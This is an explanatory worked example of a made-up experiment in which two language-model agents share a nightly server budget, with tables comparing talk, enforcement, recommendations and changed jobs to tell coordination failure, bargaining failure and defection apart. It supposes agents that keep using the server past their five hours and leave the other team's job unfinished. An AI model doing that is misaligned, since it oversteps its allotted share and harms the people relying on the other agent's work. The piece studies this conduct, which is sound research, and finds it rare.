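The following case and its numbers are invented. Two language-model agents work for different teams in a company and share a server budget. Agent 1 makes sales forecasts and agent 2 indexes documents. Each night, the budget pays for ten hours on one server, which can be any of ten types. Each agent submits an order, and the supplier accepts the orders only if both name the same type. Each agent may then use the server for five hours, which is enough for either job on any type. Forecasts run faster on some types and indexing on others, and an agent earns a bonus for finishing early. An agent can also keep working after its five hours to earn more, which may leave the other's job unfinished.

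A trial is one night with a new pair of agents, and it succeeds if both jobs finish. The agents cannot communicate, and each sees the ten types in a different random order. Only 6 of 40 pairs succeed. The others may fail because the agents don't know what their partner will order, because they overuse the server, or because each insists on the type that suits it.

The experimenter first checks the highest success rate the task allows by running two scripts that always order the same type and stop after five hours. They succeed in all 40 trials. The experimenter then tests the agents' competence by giving 40 pairs enough money for two servers, so that they have to do everything except agree and share. Of these pairs, 38 succeed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language models that overdraw a shared energy supply, also uses abundance as a control for scarcity.

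The experimenter then runs four more arms of 40 pairs on the original budget.

| Arm | Pairs that succeed | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | – |
| Irrelevant messages | 7 | 3% |
| Talk | 24 | 53% |
| Enforcement (software stops each job after five hours) | 7 | 3% |
| Recommended server type | 35 | 85% |

Irrelevant messages have no effect, so the gain from talk comes from what the agents tell each other. The enforcement result is less useful than it looks, because only 8 pairs in that arm ordered the same type and the others had no server to overuse. The recommendation arm gives better evidence about defection. In that arm, 38 pairs ordered the same type with nothing to stop them from overusing it, and both jobs finished in 35 of those pairs, so overuse can have ruined at most 3 of the nights.

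The recommended type suited agent 1 in half the pairs, 17 of which succeeded, and agent 2 in the other half, 18 of which succeeded. Neither agent refuses terms that favour the other. But a successful recommendation is consistent with either a bargaining failure or a coordination failure.

A probability calculation does not separate them either. Suppose the experimenter had decided that a remedy works if it closes more than half the gap. Earlier calibration games gave the rates used above for talk, and showed that recommendations work in 90 percent of coordination failures, 10 percent of defection cases and 80 percent of bargaining failures. If the two results are independent given the cause, the probability is 65 percent for coordination failure, 32 percent for bargaining failure and 3 percent for defection. But if just two fewer pairs had succeeded with talk, talk would have counted as a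 failure, and the same calculation would give 73 percent for bargaining failure and 16 percent for coordination failure.

The messages don't show why the pairs failed. In 13 of the 16 talking pairs that failed, the agents' last messages named different server types. The agents could have been holding out for their favourites, or each could have switched to the other's proposal at the same moment.

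The experimenter can separate these explanations by adding an arm that removes the reason to disagree but still lets the agents talk. In this arm, each job runs equally fast on every server type. If crossed messages were the problem, about 24 of 40 pairs should still succeed, whereas nearly all should if the agents were holding out. The experimenter also runs the changed jobs without letting the agents talk, in case those jobs are simply easier.

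| Jobs | Silent pairs that succeed | Talking pairs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own favourite types | 6 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Every type suits both agents equally | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

When the agents don't disagree over the server type, talking lets 37 pairs succeed instead of 24, so that disagreement explains most of the failures that remained once agents could talk. But removing it does nothing for silent pairs, which still have to guess one type out of ten. The interaction between talking and removing the disagreement is 35 percentage points, with a margin of about 23. Defection therefore plays little part, and the agents fail mainly because they can't learn what the other will order or, when they can talk, because they want different types.

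The experimenter used 320 pairs, not counting the scripts. A full factorial design with talk, enforcement and the recommendation would have needed the same number, but would have left out both arms with changed jobs. The company can solve the problem by having the agents take turns naming the server type, and it does not need to police their hours.
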